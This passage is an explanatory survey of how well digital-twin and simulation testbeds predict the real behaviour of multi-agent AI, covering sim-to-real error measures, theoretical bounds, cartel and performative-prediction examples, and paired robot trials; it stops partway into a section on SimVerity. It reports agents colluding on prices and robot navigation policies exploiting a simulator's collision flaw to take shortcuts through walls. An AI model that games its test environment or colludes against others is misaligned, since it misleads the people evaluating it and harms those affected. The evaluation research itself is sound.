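# How well digital-twin testbeds predict the real-world behaviour of multi-agent AI

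## What a digital-twin testbed is and what counts as a correct prediction

A digital-twin testbed is a simulation built to match a particular real system, such as a stretch of road, a market or a company's software. Developers run AI agents in it before releasing them into the real system. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it observes. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. A driving system's policy uses camera images to decide how to steer and brake. A shop's pricing program uses stock levels and rivals' prices to set a new price every hour. An office assistant built on a language model reads an inbox and decides which meetings to book and which files to change.

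A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and whose actions affect each other's results. Examples include two cars reaching the same merge, two shops repricing in response to each other, and a scheduling assistant and a purchasing assistant drawing on the same budget. Developers test such systems to find both ordinary faults and behaviour that no agent could produce alone. Agents may collude, coordinating with or without an agreement to gain at the expense of others. They may escalate, each responding to the other with more forceful action. They may also show emergent coordination, which is joint behaviour that no designer specified and that appears only when the agents interact. Developers can use a simulation to predict these behaviours only if its results carry over to reality, and results can carry over in one sense but not in another.

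### Twins, shadows and sandboxes

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, where it meant a simulation that used one vehicle's sensor data and service history to mirror its life. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (National Academies, 2024) uses a strict definition, in which a twin imitates a natural, engineered or social system, takes in fresh data from that system, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways between the twin and the system. For example, a twin of an aircraft engine takes in data after a flight, and its forecasts then affect when mechanics service the engine. Several experts told the report's committee that the field has no agreed definition.

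Usage is much looser than that. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted publications by how the copy connects to the original. Data does not flow automatically between them in a digital model, flows automatically only from the original to the copy in a digital shadow, and flows automatically both ways in a digital twin. Few of the publications described full twins. In medicine, *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* found that only 18 of 149 studies fully met the National Academies' criteria, and *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use* found two-way communication in only 8 of the 55 definitions that authors offered. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, classed 19 of 22 studies as full twins, but only after excluding every paper whose twin was missing or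 unclear.

Most of the "twins" in which developers test AI agents are ordinary simulators or sandboxes (isolated copies of a computer system where actions have no outside effect). Salesforce, a maker of business software, says its simulated companies for testing office agents act "much like a digital twin of a business". That environment, *CRMArena-Pro*, is a sandbox account filled with synthetic customer records. It resembles businesses in general but does not copy a particular one. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) classifies this sort of isolated simulation as a digital model or a shadow.

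A live feed keeps a strict digital twin current on whatever the sensors measure, such as traffic volume or the orders waiting on an exchange, but it cannot supply data on how the real system responds to an agent that nobody has released yet. At the moment of release, when the forecast matters most, the twin therefore lacks the same data as a plain simulator.

### Fidelity and predictivity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real system in some stated respect, such as the look of a street, the rules of an exchange or the error messages of calendar software. Predictivity is how well results in the simulation forecast results in reality. Writers often use "fidelity" for both. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that fidelity ordinarily means accuracy on a fixed dataset, but that in reinforcement learning, where agents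 learn by trial and error, it means how well policies trained in the simulator perform once deployed. This second meaning is close to predictivity.

A simulator can resemble the real system in ways that don't affect the test. Paull and Courchesne, in *On Assessing the Value of Simulation for Robotics*, therefore ask only for "task-conditioned fidelity", meaning that a simulator must reproduce whatever affects the task and may get the rest wrong. They also distinguish how well a simulator predicts a robot's performance from how useful it is for training. Training in a crude simulator may improve a robot a great deal even when the robot's score there poorly predicts its score in the real world.

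A simulator that predicts individual agents' behaviour poorly can still help forecast their combined behaviour. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) re-examines two deployments of automatic ordering policies at a major retailer, covering about 20,000 and 100,000 products. It treats each product as an agent that places its own orders, with all deliveries competing for the same receiving capacity. Product by product, the simulator's order quantities matched the real ones poorly, with an R² of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.92 for sales. Yet a forecasting model trained only on simulated runs of the new policy predicted total deliveries better than the same model trained on real records from earlier policies. Its average error was 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points lower in one deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 points lower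 in the other. These results come from one simulator in one line of business, and totals are easier to predict because errors on single products can cancel. The simulator also matched reality better for products that had run under the new policy than for those under the old one, so a fidelity score is incomplete unless it specifies the policy.

The same study separates reproducing a known event from forecasting a new one. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator the demand, prices and delivery times that had actually occurred, its totals came within about 13% of the real ones in one deployment and 12% in the other. Their forecasting model, which used only what a planner would have known at the time, did about as well, so hindsight added little accuracy here. Hindsight can make a much larger difference in other cases. For example, a developer who adjusts a simulated market until it reproduces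 last year's crash has shown that the simulator can produce that crash, but hasn't tested whether it would have done so beforehand or would produce the next one.

Another weakness of replay, which grows with the number of agents, is that recorded behaviour cannot respond to what the tested agent does. The ordering simulator takes demand from the record and assumes that the agents' orders do not affect it. That assumption is roughly reasonable for shoppers but false for rival pricing programs, which react to every price the tested agent sets.

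### Possibility, ranking and rate

Predictions from a simulation come in three strengths. A possibility prediction is a forecast that a behaviour can occur, such as two pricing programs settling on a high price without communicating. A ranking prediction is a forecast that one system will do better than another. A rate prediction is a forecast of how often something will happen, such as one collision per million miles.

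Showing that a behaviour is possible takes the least evidence. One well-documented run is enough to show that it can occur in the simulation, and later runs without it do not overturn that finding. For this reason, *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for recording the results of agent tests, keeps one ledger for whether a behaviour has happened at least once and another for whether it recurs on re-testing. Applying the finding to the real world still assumes that the behaviour did not depend on something available to the agents only in the simulation. For example, if simulated shops see each other's prices instantly but real shops see them a day late, collusion found in the simulation may not occur in reality.

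A run of clean tests is weaker evidence than it looks when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much weaker. If a system fails once in a hundred trials, 299 trials are enough to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. If it fails once in a thousand, it has about a 59% chance of passing 520 trials (0.999^520 ≈ 0.59), so passing them all hardly helps distinguish it from a system that fails half as often. The arithmetic assumes independent trials, which is a generous assumption for multi-agent tests. Fifty agents trading with each other for one simulated day share the same prices and shocks, so they may be closer to one trial than fifty.

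Predicting a failure rate requires the right mix of situations as well as enough trials. Tests written to provoke bad behaviour contain far more provocation than ordinary use, so their failure rates don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to fix this by running a new OpenAI model on past users' conversations before its release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. Direction of change is easier to predict than a rate, and is closer to a ranking of the new model against the old one.

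### Measuring the error

The basic measure is the sim-to-real gap. For a policy π,

G(π) = score in simulation − score in reality,

with the same scoring rule on both sides. A positive gap means that the simulation flattered the agent.

Developers who compare several policies often report a correlation instead. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which Kadian and colleagues introduced for robot navigation, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of policies. It equals 1 when the real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line against the simulated ones. It takes no notice of where the line lies. An invented example shows what that leaves out. Suppose that developers test five policies and that the scores are success rates:

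| Policy | Simulation | Reality | G(π) | Failures forecast | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10% | 40% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 15% | 45% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 20% | 50% |
| D | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 25% | 55% |
| E | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 30% | 60% |

The correlation is 1 and the ranking is perfect, so a developer who wants the best of the five policies will choose correctly. But every predicted success rate is 0.30 too high. This error matters most for A, the policy the developer will pick, because A fails four times as often as predicted, while E fails only twice as often.

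A constant error is harmless once measured, because one can subtract it, but measuring it takes real trials. Wang and colleagues began correcting their forecasts after four weeks of live data and cut the error by up to 2.5 percentage points. That procedure is sensible for warehouse deliveries but not for collisions. The error also isn't always constant. In a test of robot policies in *PrimeSim* (2026), one learned simulator reached a correlation of 0.91, yet its scores for the three strongest policies were 12 to 18 points too low. The reference was a conventional simulator rather than the physical world, but predictions can correlate well with either one and still have uneven errors.

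A rank reversal is a pair of policies that the simulation puts in the wrong order. Even small differences between simulated and real scores can cause one. If two policies score 0.81 and 0.80 in simulation but 0.79 and 0.82 in reality, the differences average to zero, yet the developer releases the worse policy. The usual summary of how well the two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated and real rankings of five robot policies and found that agreement depended on what the testers varied. When they reworded the instructions, a simulator called VLA-Arena put all five policies in the correct order, for a correlation of 1. When they changed the lighting and image quality, the correlation was 0.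 With only five policies, a couple of swaps changes the correlation a lot, so neither figure is precise, but an average of the two would not describe how well the simulator ranks policies under either condition.

The most direct measure for deciding whether to release an agent is the false-clearance risk, the probability that the agent fails a test in reality after passing the same test in simulation. If an agent passes 200 scenarios in simulation and then fails 20 of them in reality, the estimated risk is 20/200, or 10%. With a sample of that size, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%.

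An average gap of zero doesn't rule out this risk. Suppose that the full test had 250 scenarios, and that the agent failed the other 50 in simulation but passed 20 of those in reality. It then passes 200 of 250 in both settings, so G(π) is zero, yet 20 of its 50 real failures are in scenarios it passed in simulation. A perfect correlation doesn't rule out the risk either. If the pass mark for the five policies in the table were 0.70, all five would pass in simulation and fail in reality, so the false-clearance rate would be 100% even though the correlation is 1. Estimating the risk requires running cleared agents in reality and recording the results.

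### Where the gap comes from

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of the gap into four groups based on the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step.

- **Observation:** the agent sees something different. Cameras get dirty, and users make typing errors or write in another language.
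- **Action:** the same choice has a different effect or is harder to make. Brakes respond late, and a real office system offers several tools with nearly the same name.
- **Transition:** the world moves on differently after the action. Tyres slip, and a request to a server times out halfway.
- **Reward:** the score in simulation leaves out something that counts in reality, such as delay or the fee for each use of a tool.

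Their worked example is an observation gap. Software tools usually expect entries in English, and the requests in test suites are usually in English too. When researchers gave the requests in Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. Often the models interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in the entries in the user's language. An English-only test would have missed most of those errors.

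This division describes one agent facing an environment. In a multi-agent system the other agents are part of that environment, and their behaviour is a fifth source of error. Suppose that the world moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) when two agents take actions a₁ and a₂, and that the second agent follows policy π₂. What the first agent meets is then

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the possible actions a₂.

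A simulator can have the physics or the market rules T exactly right and still get T₁ wrong because its model of π₂ is wrong. This is formally a transition gap, but it deserves its own heading because the remedy is different. Measuring tyres more accurately doesn't fix it, and π₂ can change overnight when another company updates its software. Paull and Courchesne list the movement of other agents among the things a robot simulator may get wrong.

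Human users are the best-measured case so far. Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) kept the agent, the 165 airline and retail tasks and the scoring fixed, replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people, and compared those people with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which raised the agent's success rate above what it achieved with people. The best simulated customer scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to human users, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The people were paid volunteers playing a part and had no personal stake in the outcome, so the gap between simulated and real customers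 may well be larger.

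## What theory says about predicting agents that interact

Other agents are a separate source of error in a simulation, and even small errors in predicting them can matter, for four reasons. The errors build up over time. They can shift a group from one pattern of behaviour to another. Agents and people change what they do once a new system arrives, and rare failures may never come up in testing. Each of these arguments rests on assumptions that only some real systems meet.

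### How errors accumulate

The simulation lemma is a theorem that limits how far an agent's score in simulation can be from its score in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it as a step towards showing that an agent can learn to act well in an unknown environment in a reasonable time. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a more convenient modern form. Suppose that the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t as much as one now. The total, called the value, is then at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Let ε be the simulator's error per step in total variation, meaning the most by which it misstates the probability of any set of next states. If the simulator has the rewards right, then

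|value in simulation − value in reality| ≤ γε/(1−γ)².

The square comes from multiplying two factors of 1/(1−γ). One is the most a run can gain or lose after it goes to the wrong state, and the other is the effective number of steps, after discounting, at which it can go wrong.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 1 point out of 100. Now suppose there are 20 other agents, and the simulator has the rules of the environment exactly right but misjudges each agent's next action by 0.0001. If the agents choose independently in any given state, the errors in their joint action can add up to ε = 0.002, and the bound rises to about 20 points. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound for agents that train against learned models of their opponents. That bound also contains the sum of the opponent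 models' errors, multiplied by roughly the number of simulated steps. The paper's training method therefore uses the less accurate models for fewer steps and queries the real opponents for the rest. A testbed could do the same only if other companies let its developers query their agents.

These figures describe the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction and is never corrected. Lobel and Parr construct such a case with two worlds. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1, and in the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with a reward of 0. They also show that the original lemma overcounts errors because it treats runs that have already gone wrong as if they could go wrong again. Their corrected bound, the tightest possible without further assumptions, gives 0.98 and 16.5 points for the two cases above. The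 correction makes little difference here, but errors in many real systems have less lasting effects than in the constructed case. If a simulated driver brakes slightly late but is following normally again a few seconds later, most of the error disappears.

Some newer bounds make this kind of assumption. *IDEA* (2026), a method for moving multi-agent control policies from simulation to reality, measures the distance between the simulated and real next states and assumes that nearby states have similar values. If the distance is at most d and the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the total error is at most γLd/(1−γ), where 1−γ is not squared. The assumption is reasonable for a small position error on an open road, but it fails where a few centimetres separate a near miss from a collision.

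The direction of the error also matters, but the lemma does not account for it. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, a 2026 analysis of agents that must keep some cost below a limit, the sim-to-real gap increases the data needed only when the simulator understates that cost.

Developers rarely know ε in practice. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) proves a version of the lemma for language-model agents, whose behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. Its simulator copies a real job in which the model GPT-6.1 Sol managed two workers in Cairo over chat and tried to get as many desk lamps built as possible. The bound weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs, so errors about shops that the agent never contacts don't affect it. Ahmed and Khalil don't estimate the errors, and doing so would probably be hard. In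 the real job, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases. Estimating that rate to within 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 repeats of the job. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so estimating the rate to within 0.0001 would take about 65 million cases.

The lemma also assumes that every agent follows the same policy in simulation and in reality. By Lobel and Parr's argument, developers who instead pick the policy with the highest simulated value may fall short of the best real policy by as much as twice the bound. The problem is more serious when the other agents also choose their policies, because a small error can then change their choices.

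### When a small difference changes the outcome

Cartels provide a simple example. Suppose that n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, that buyers all go to the cheapest seller, and that everyone sees every price immediately. If all the sellers charge what a monopolist would, they share a profit of Π per period and each gets Π/n. Each also threatens to answer any price cut with a permanent price war, in which everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. A seller who undercuts the others slightly takes almost all of Π once and then nothing. A seller who keeps to the high price earns

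Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = (Π/n)/(1−δ),

where δ is the discount factor, as economists usually write it. Keeping to the high price pays if (Π/n)/(1−δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. At δ = 0.6, two sellers can sustain the cartel and three cannot. A digital twin that leaves out one small seller would therefore allow for a cartel in a market where the theory predicts competition. The timing of information can also change the prediction. If rivals notice a price cut only after the seller has profited from it for k periods, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. With k = 2 and δ = 0.6, δ^k is 0.36, which is below the two-seller threshold of 0.5, so even two sellers cannot sustain the cartel.

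These jumps are consistent with the simulation lemma because the lemma covers only fixed policies, which earn similar amounts in similar worlds. In the cartel example, a modest difference between the worlds changes which policy is worth following.

Above the threshold, the theory has a different weakness. It allows too many prices to predict which one sellers will charge. Π cancels out of the condition, so the same threat can support any price between cost and the monopoly price. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by changing only its own policy. A simulator could have every cost, customer and discount factor exactly right and still be consistent with all of these prices. The price a group of learning agents reaches depends on how they learn and where they start, so developers have to test the actual pricing agents to find it.

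Equilibria do carry over approximately from simulation to reality. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove that if every payoff in one game is within ε of the matching payoff in another, each equilibrium of the first is a 2ε-equilibrium of the second, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2ε by changing its policy. They also note that small changes in payoffs can create or remove exact equilibria. In the cartel example, suppose that δ is 0.52 in the twin and 0.48 in the real market. Two sellers can then sustain the cartel in the twin but not, strictly, in the market. Yet a real seller would gain only about 4% of one period's monopoly profit by breaking it, and a slow or cautious seller might not bother. The theorem requires accurate payoffs for every combination of policies, including combinations that no one has ever tried.

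Payoff errors can be especially misleading when one side moves first. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) studies a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it. It shows that a policy pair that is nearly optimal in the model stays nearly optimal in reality, provided that the model is accurate about what the follower earns under each pair of policies and what the leader earns once the follower has responded. Accuracy about the leader's payoff for each pair of policies isn't enough, because an error in the follower's payoffs may change its best response. Suppose a follower earns 1.00 from one response and 0.99 from another, while the leader earns 10 from the first and 0 from the second. An error of 0.02 in the follower's payoff can reverse its choice and reduce the leader's payoff from 10 to 0.

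A developer can model other agents without knowing their payoffs by copying their behaviour from records, but the copy can fail when an agent does something the records don't cover. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to give a group of agents recommendations by imitating an expert. In the paper's example, the learned policy matches the expert's in every situation that occurs while all the agents obey. When one agent deviates, the group reaches a situation missing from the records, and the learned policy can respond badly. Agents can then have a stronger incentive to deviate than they had under the expert, and the difference can grow in proportion to the length of the task, however much data the learner has. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that the problem can remain even when the learner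 knows the rules of the environment exactly, so the records must cover what happens after a single agent deviates.

A cartel is an example of this problem. The threat of a price war holds it together, but if the threat works, no price war happens and the sales records don't contain one. A simulated rival trained on those records could reproduce every past price and still respond wrongly to the first price cut. Tang and colleagues propose either using data that cover such deviations or letting the learner question an expert about them. For a testbed, that means deliberately provoking the real agents or getting access to their software.

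### How agents and people adapt to a new system

The arguments so far assume that the real system is the same before and after the test. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters cannot safely predict the effect of a new government policy from patterns in past data, because those patterns reflect how people responded to the old policy, and people will adjust to the new one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies equally to a twin built from records of a market or a road made before a new agent arrived.

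*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalises the idea that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. The paper replaces the fixed data distribution D of ordinary machine learning with D(θ), which depends on the model θ in use. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Testing a new model θ₁ on records collected under the old model θ₀ measures its error on D(θ₀), but the error that matters after release is on D(θ₁).

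Retraining on new data sometimes solves the problem. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a feature worth +1 or −1. The true strength of the relationship is μ + εθ, where θ is the strength the deployed model assumes and ε now measures how strongly predictions affect outcomes. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a developer who starts with θ = 0.2 finds after release that the true strength is 0.24. Retraining on that data changes the true strength to 0.248, and with further rounds it converges to μ/(1−ε) = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because the model is the best available for the data that result from its use.

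Retraining can also alternate between forecasts without ever settling. In another example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, much as a road empties when an app forecasts a jam and fills when it forecasts clear traffic. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. If any of these conditions fails, it may not converge.

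The problem becomes harder when several organisations release models that affect the same data. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies this case, in which the data distribution depends on all the models together, and finds that the models converge under some conditions and behave chaotically under others. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists a particular form of data shift among the conditions under which the paper's stable and best outcomes coincide. In the chaotic case, even if a simulation models every agent almost perfectly, tiny differences at the start grow until the simulated path is of little use for predicting the real one.

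Recent results are more encouraging about stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no-regret algorithms, a broad class whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, reach performative stability however the data respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method meant to reach stability with few releases, even when responses are as abrupt as the one in the road example. The stable solution may be a random mixture of models. On the road, for instance, an app could switch at random between a forecast of exactly one half and one just below it, and no single forecast would then do noticeably better on the resulting data. But these methods find a stable state, which may still be a bad one, by releasing models and observing what happens. The results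 don't show that a simulation can predict in advance which stable state a developer will reach.

### How rare events escape tests

Kaur's calculation of how easily a faulty system passes a series of tests also works in reverse. Setting the chance of n clean runs, (1−p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the clean record, known as the 95% upper bound:

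p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.003, or 3,000 failures in a million interactions. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million such runs.

More runs cannot make up for an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated and real distributions of whole runs differ by d in total variation, the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by up to d. After n simulated runs without a failure, the upper bound on the real failure rate is therefore about 3/n + d. An error of 0.0001 per step over 100 steps allows d to reach about 0.01. With that d, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with up to 13,000 real failures per million runs, and even an unlimited number of clean runs would be compatible with up to 10,000.

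The bound's assumption of independent runs is especially doubtful when the agents are copies of one model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a failure they call monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 clean results by running 50 copies in each of 20 simulated worlds. If copies in the same world always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%. The results of real copies will usually be partly correlated, and the right bound depends on how strong the correlation is.

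Shared weaknesses also affect how much harm a given failure rate can cause after release. A thousand independent failures spread over a year may each be easy to repair. If a thousand copies fail on the same morning because they all misread the same message, the whole system may shut down, even though the average failure rate is the same. Testing one copy at a time can estimate that rate but not how often copies will fail together, which is one reason Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

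### Why groups can be easier to predict

However, errors about individuals can partly cancel in a total, as in the retailer's ordering simulator. If a simulator's errors about N agents are independent and each has a typical size σ, the error in the agents' average is about σ/√N. With 10,000 agents, that is a hundredth of the typical individual error.

Averaging does not cancel errors that the agents share. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the typical error in the average is σ√(ρ + (1−ρ)/N). With ρ = 0.1, it never falls below about a third of the individual error, however many agents there are. Totals over thousands of copies of one language model may therefore be harder to predict than totals over thousands of different drivers or shoppers.

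Mean-field game theory extends the argument to agents that respond to each other. It replaces the many separate opponents with the distribution of the whole population, on which each agent has a negligible effect. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches*, combines this with robust training, which chooses a policy by its worst result across a set of possible environments instead of its result in one simulator. Wang accepts that interaction can amplify a simulator's errors, but proves that a policy computed with the mean-field approximation is also close to an equilibrium for a large finite population. The proof needs stabilising assumptions that the ordinary version, without model error, does not. To give explicit limits on the error for a given number of agents, Wang also assumes that the dynamics are contractive, which roughly means that disturbances die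 down. Because the theory treats each agent's effect on the population as negligible, it suits heavy traffic better than two cars at a merge or a market with three sellers.

Training or testing in several different simulators can also help. *PolySim* (2025), which presents a training method for humanoid robots, proves that a mixture of simulators has a smaller bound on the sim-to-real gap than any single one, assuming the mixture is closer to reality than each of its members. That assumption is plausible if the simulators err in different directions, but not if they all leave out the same thing. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues recommend varying conditions such as how often tools time out. In Memphis, Ahmed and Khalil similarly draw new values for facts that nobody observed, such as the stock of shops the workers never visited, so that a result that holds across the draws doesn't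 depend on one guess about the city.

Robust training can give a lower bound on an agent's real score, but not an estimate of it. The bound is the agent's worst score across the set of environments the developer considered, and it holds if the real environment belongs to that set. In a multi-agent system, the set has to include the ways other agents might respond, as well as different road surfaces or server delays. If it includes every response a rival could make, the bound may be too low to help anyone decide whether to release the agent.

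## Paired and field trials with robots, singly and in teams

A paired trial runs the same agent on matched tasks in simulation and in reality, so it measures the error that the theorems can only bound. Robots suit this design because researchers can return a robot to its starting point and repeat the task. Researchers have run many paired trials with single robots but fewer with teams, whose members can knock each other off course.

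### A scanned room and its replica

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine navigation models in a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres and in a virtual replica built from 3D scans. Each model had to steer a small wheeled robot past cardboard obstacles and stop within 20 centimetres of a target. Each model attempted five routes in each of three obstacle layouts, three times per route, which gave 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

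When the simulator, Habitat, initially used roughly the settings of a public 2019 robot-navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely, so the simulated rates were of little use for telling which model was better. A second score, which also rewards short routes, correlated better, at 0.603, but still put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

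Much of the gap came from the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something. The scoring treated the slide as a straight line, even where that line passed through the wall, and models trained by trial and error learned to take shortcuts this way.

Kadian and colleagues then tested sliding on and off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements to find the combination that best matched the real results. Turning sliding off and removing the movement error raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the number of misordered pairs to five. This combination was the most predictive even though no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the movement error was wrong.

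The figure of 0.844 measures fit rather than predictive accuracy, because the same nine models were used to choose the settings and to score them. Some of the improvement may be luck, but probably not most of it, because the sliding has a clear physical explanation. Running a tenth model on the robot after the retuning would have been a fairer test.

How useful the simulated results are also depends on whether the developer wants to predict the models' scores or find the best model. In the published route scores, the nine models scored about 0.10 higher on average under the original settings than in reality, and about 0.05 lower under the retuned settings. The model that did best in reality came first under both, but only narrowly under the original settings, where it scored 0.81 and two rivals scored 0.80. In reality it scored 0.74, and those rivals scored 0.58 and 0.61.

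### Robot arms and partial realism

Robot arms are harder to simulate than wheeled robots because they have to grip and move things, and a slight error in a grasp can ruin the task. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER and compared it with two real robot set-ups over about 1,500 trials. The policies had learned from recordings of real robots, and the simulator was used only to evaluate them.

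Li and colleagues deliberately built a simulation simpler than a full digital twin. They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed the recorded movements of the real one, placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the arm. They tested six policies on one of the robots, which had to pick up a drinks can, move objects next to each other, and open and close drawers. The correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924 over these tasks. A common shortcut, measuring how closely a policy's actions match recorded ones, had a correlation of only 0.308 with real success.

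The 0.924 is partly the result of an easy comparison. Three of the six policies were the same model at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, and almost any sensible test would distinguish the first of these from the last.

Li and colleagues also tested a prediction they had made in advance, which is stronger evidence. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never picked up the can when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. Li and colleagues then covered the real arm in several kinds of gift wrap and found the same difference between the two policies.

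Making the simulation look more realistic did not always make it more predictive. On the drawer tasks, the average difference between simulated and real success rates was 0.27 with no visual matching and 0.14 when the background, drawer and arm all matched. When Li and colleagues matched the drawer and arm but left the artificial background, the difference was 0.33. They suspect that inconsistent scenes disrupt the policies. Changing an object's weight or friction within plausible limits moved success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. These results apply to rigid objects and fixed cameras, and could be quite different for cloth or liquids.

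*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. It turns a video of a tabletop into a simulated copy in about five minutes per object, using a vision-language model to guess each object's mass and friction. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.911. The correlation for an earlier system, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS predicts better when developers first train the policies a little on its images, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped that step for both systems.

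Another of their experiments shows the size of the error. They used simulated demonstrations to train two policies and compared them with an untrained starting policy on 13 tasks that the demonstrations covered and 7 that they did not. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Covered tasks, simulation | Covered tasks, reality | New tasks, simulation | New tasks, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
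| Starting policy, no simulated training | 30 | 28 | 37 | 26 |
| General model after simulated training | 51 | 45 | 45 | 29 |
| Starting policy after simulated training | 61 | 46 | 33 | 26 |

The simulation overstated success in all six comparisons. On the covered tasks, it overstated the starting policy's success by 2 points before the simulated training and by 15 points afterwards. It also put one trained policy 10 points ahead of the other, when the two were practically equal in reality. Differences of a few points may be chance, but one would expect this pattern if policies learn quirks of the simulator that trains them, as the sliding robots did. The training still raised real success on the covered tasks from 28% to 46%. A developer who trains and tests in the same simulator should trust its scores less than one who uses it only for testing.

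### When the result depends on the moment of checking

In the robot-arm trials, a task either succeeded or failed. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *SimVerity* that the result can depend on when and how the tester checks. They sent matched commands to lights in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, then checked the results at set times, starting a twentieth of a second after the command. They checked whether the system's report of completion was right, whether the software had recorded the correct state and, using a camera, whether the lamp itself had changed. They made a final check after everything had settled.

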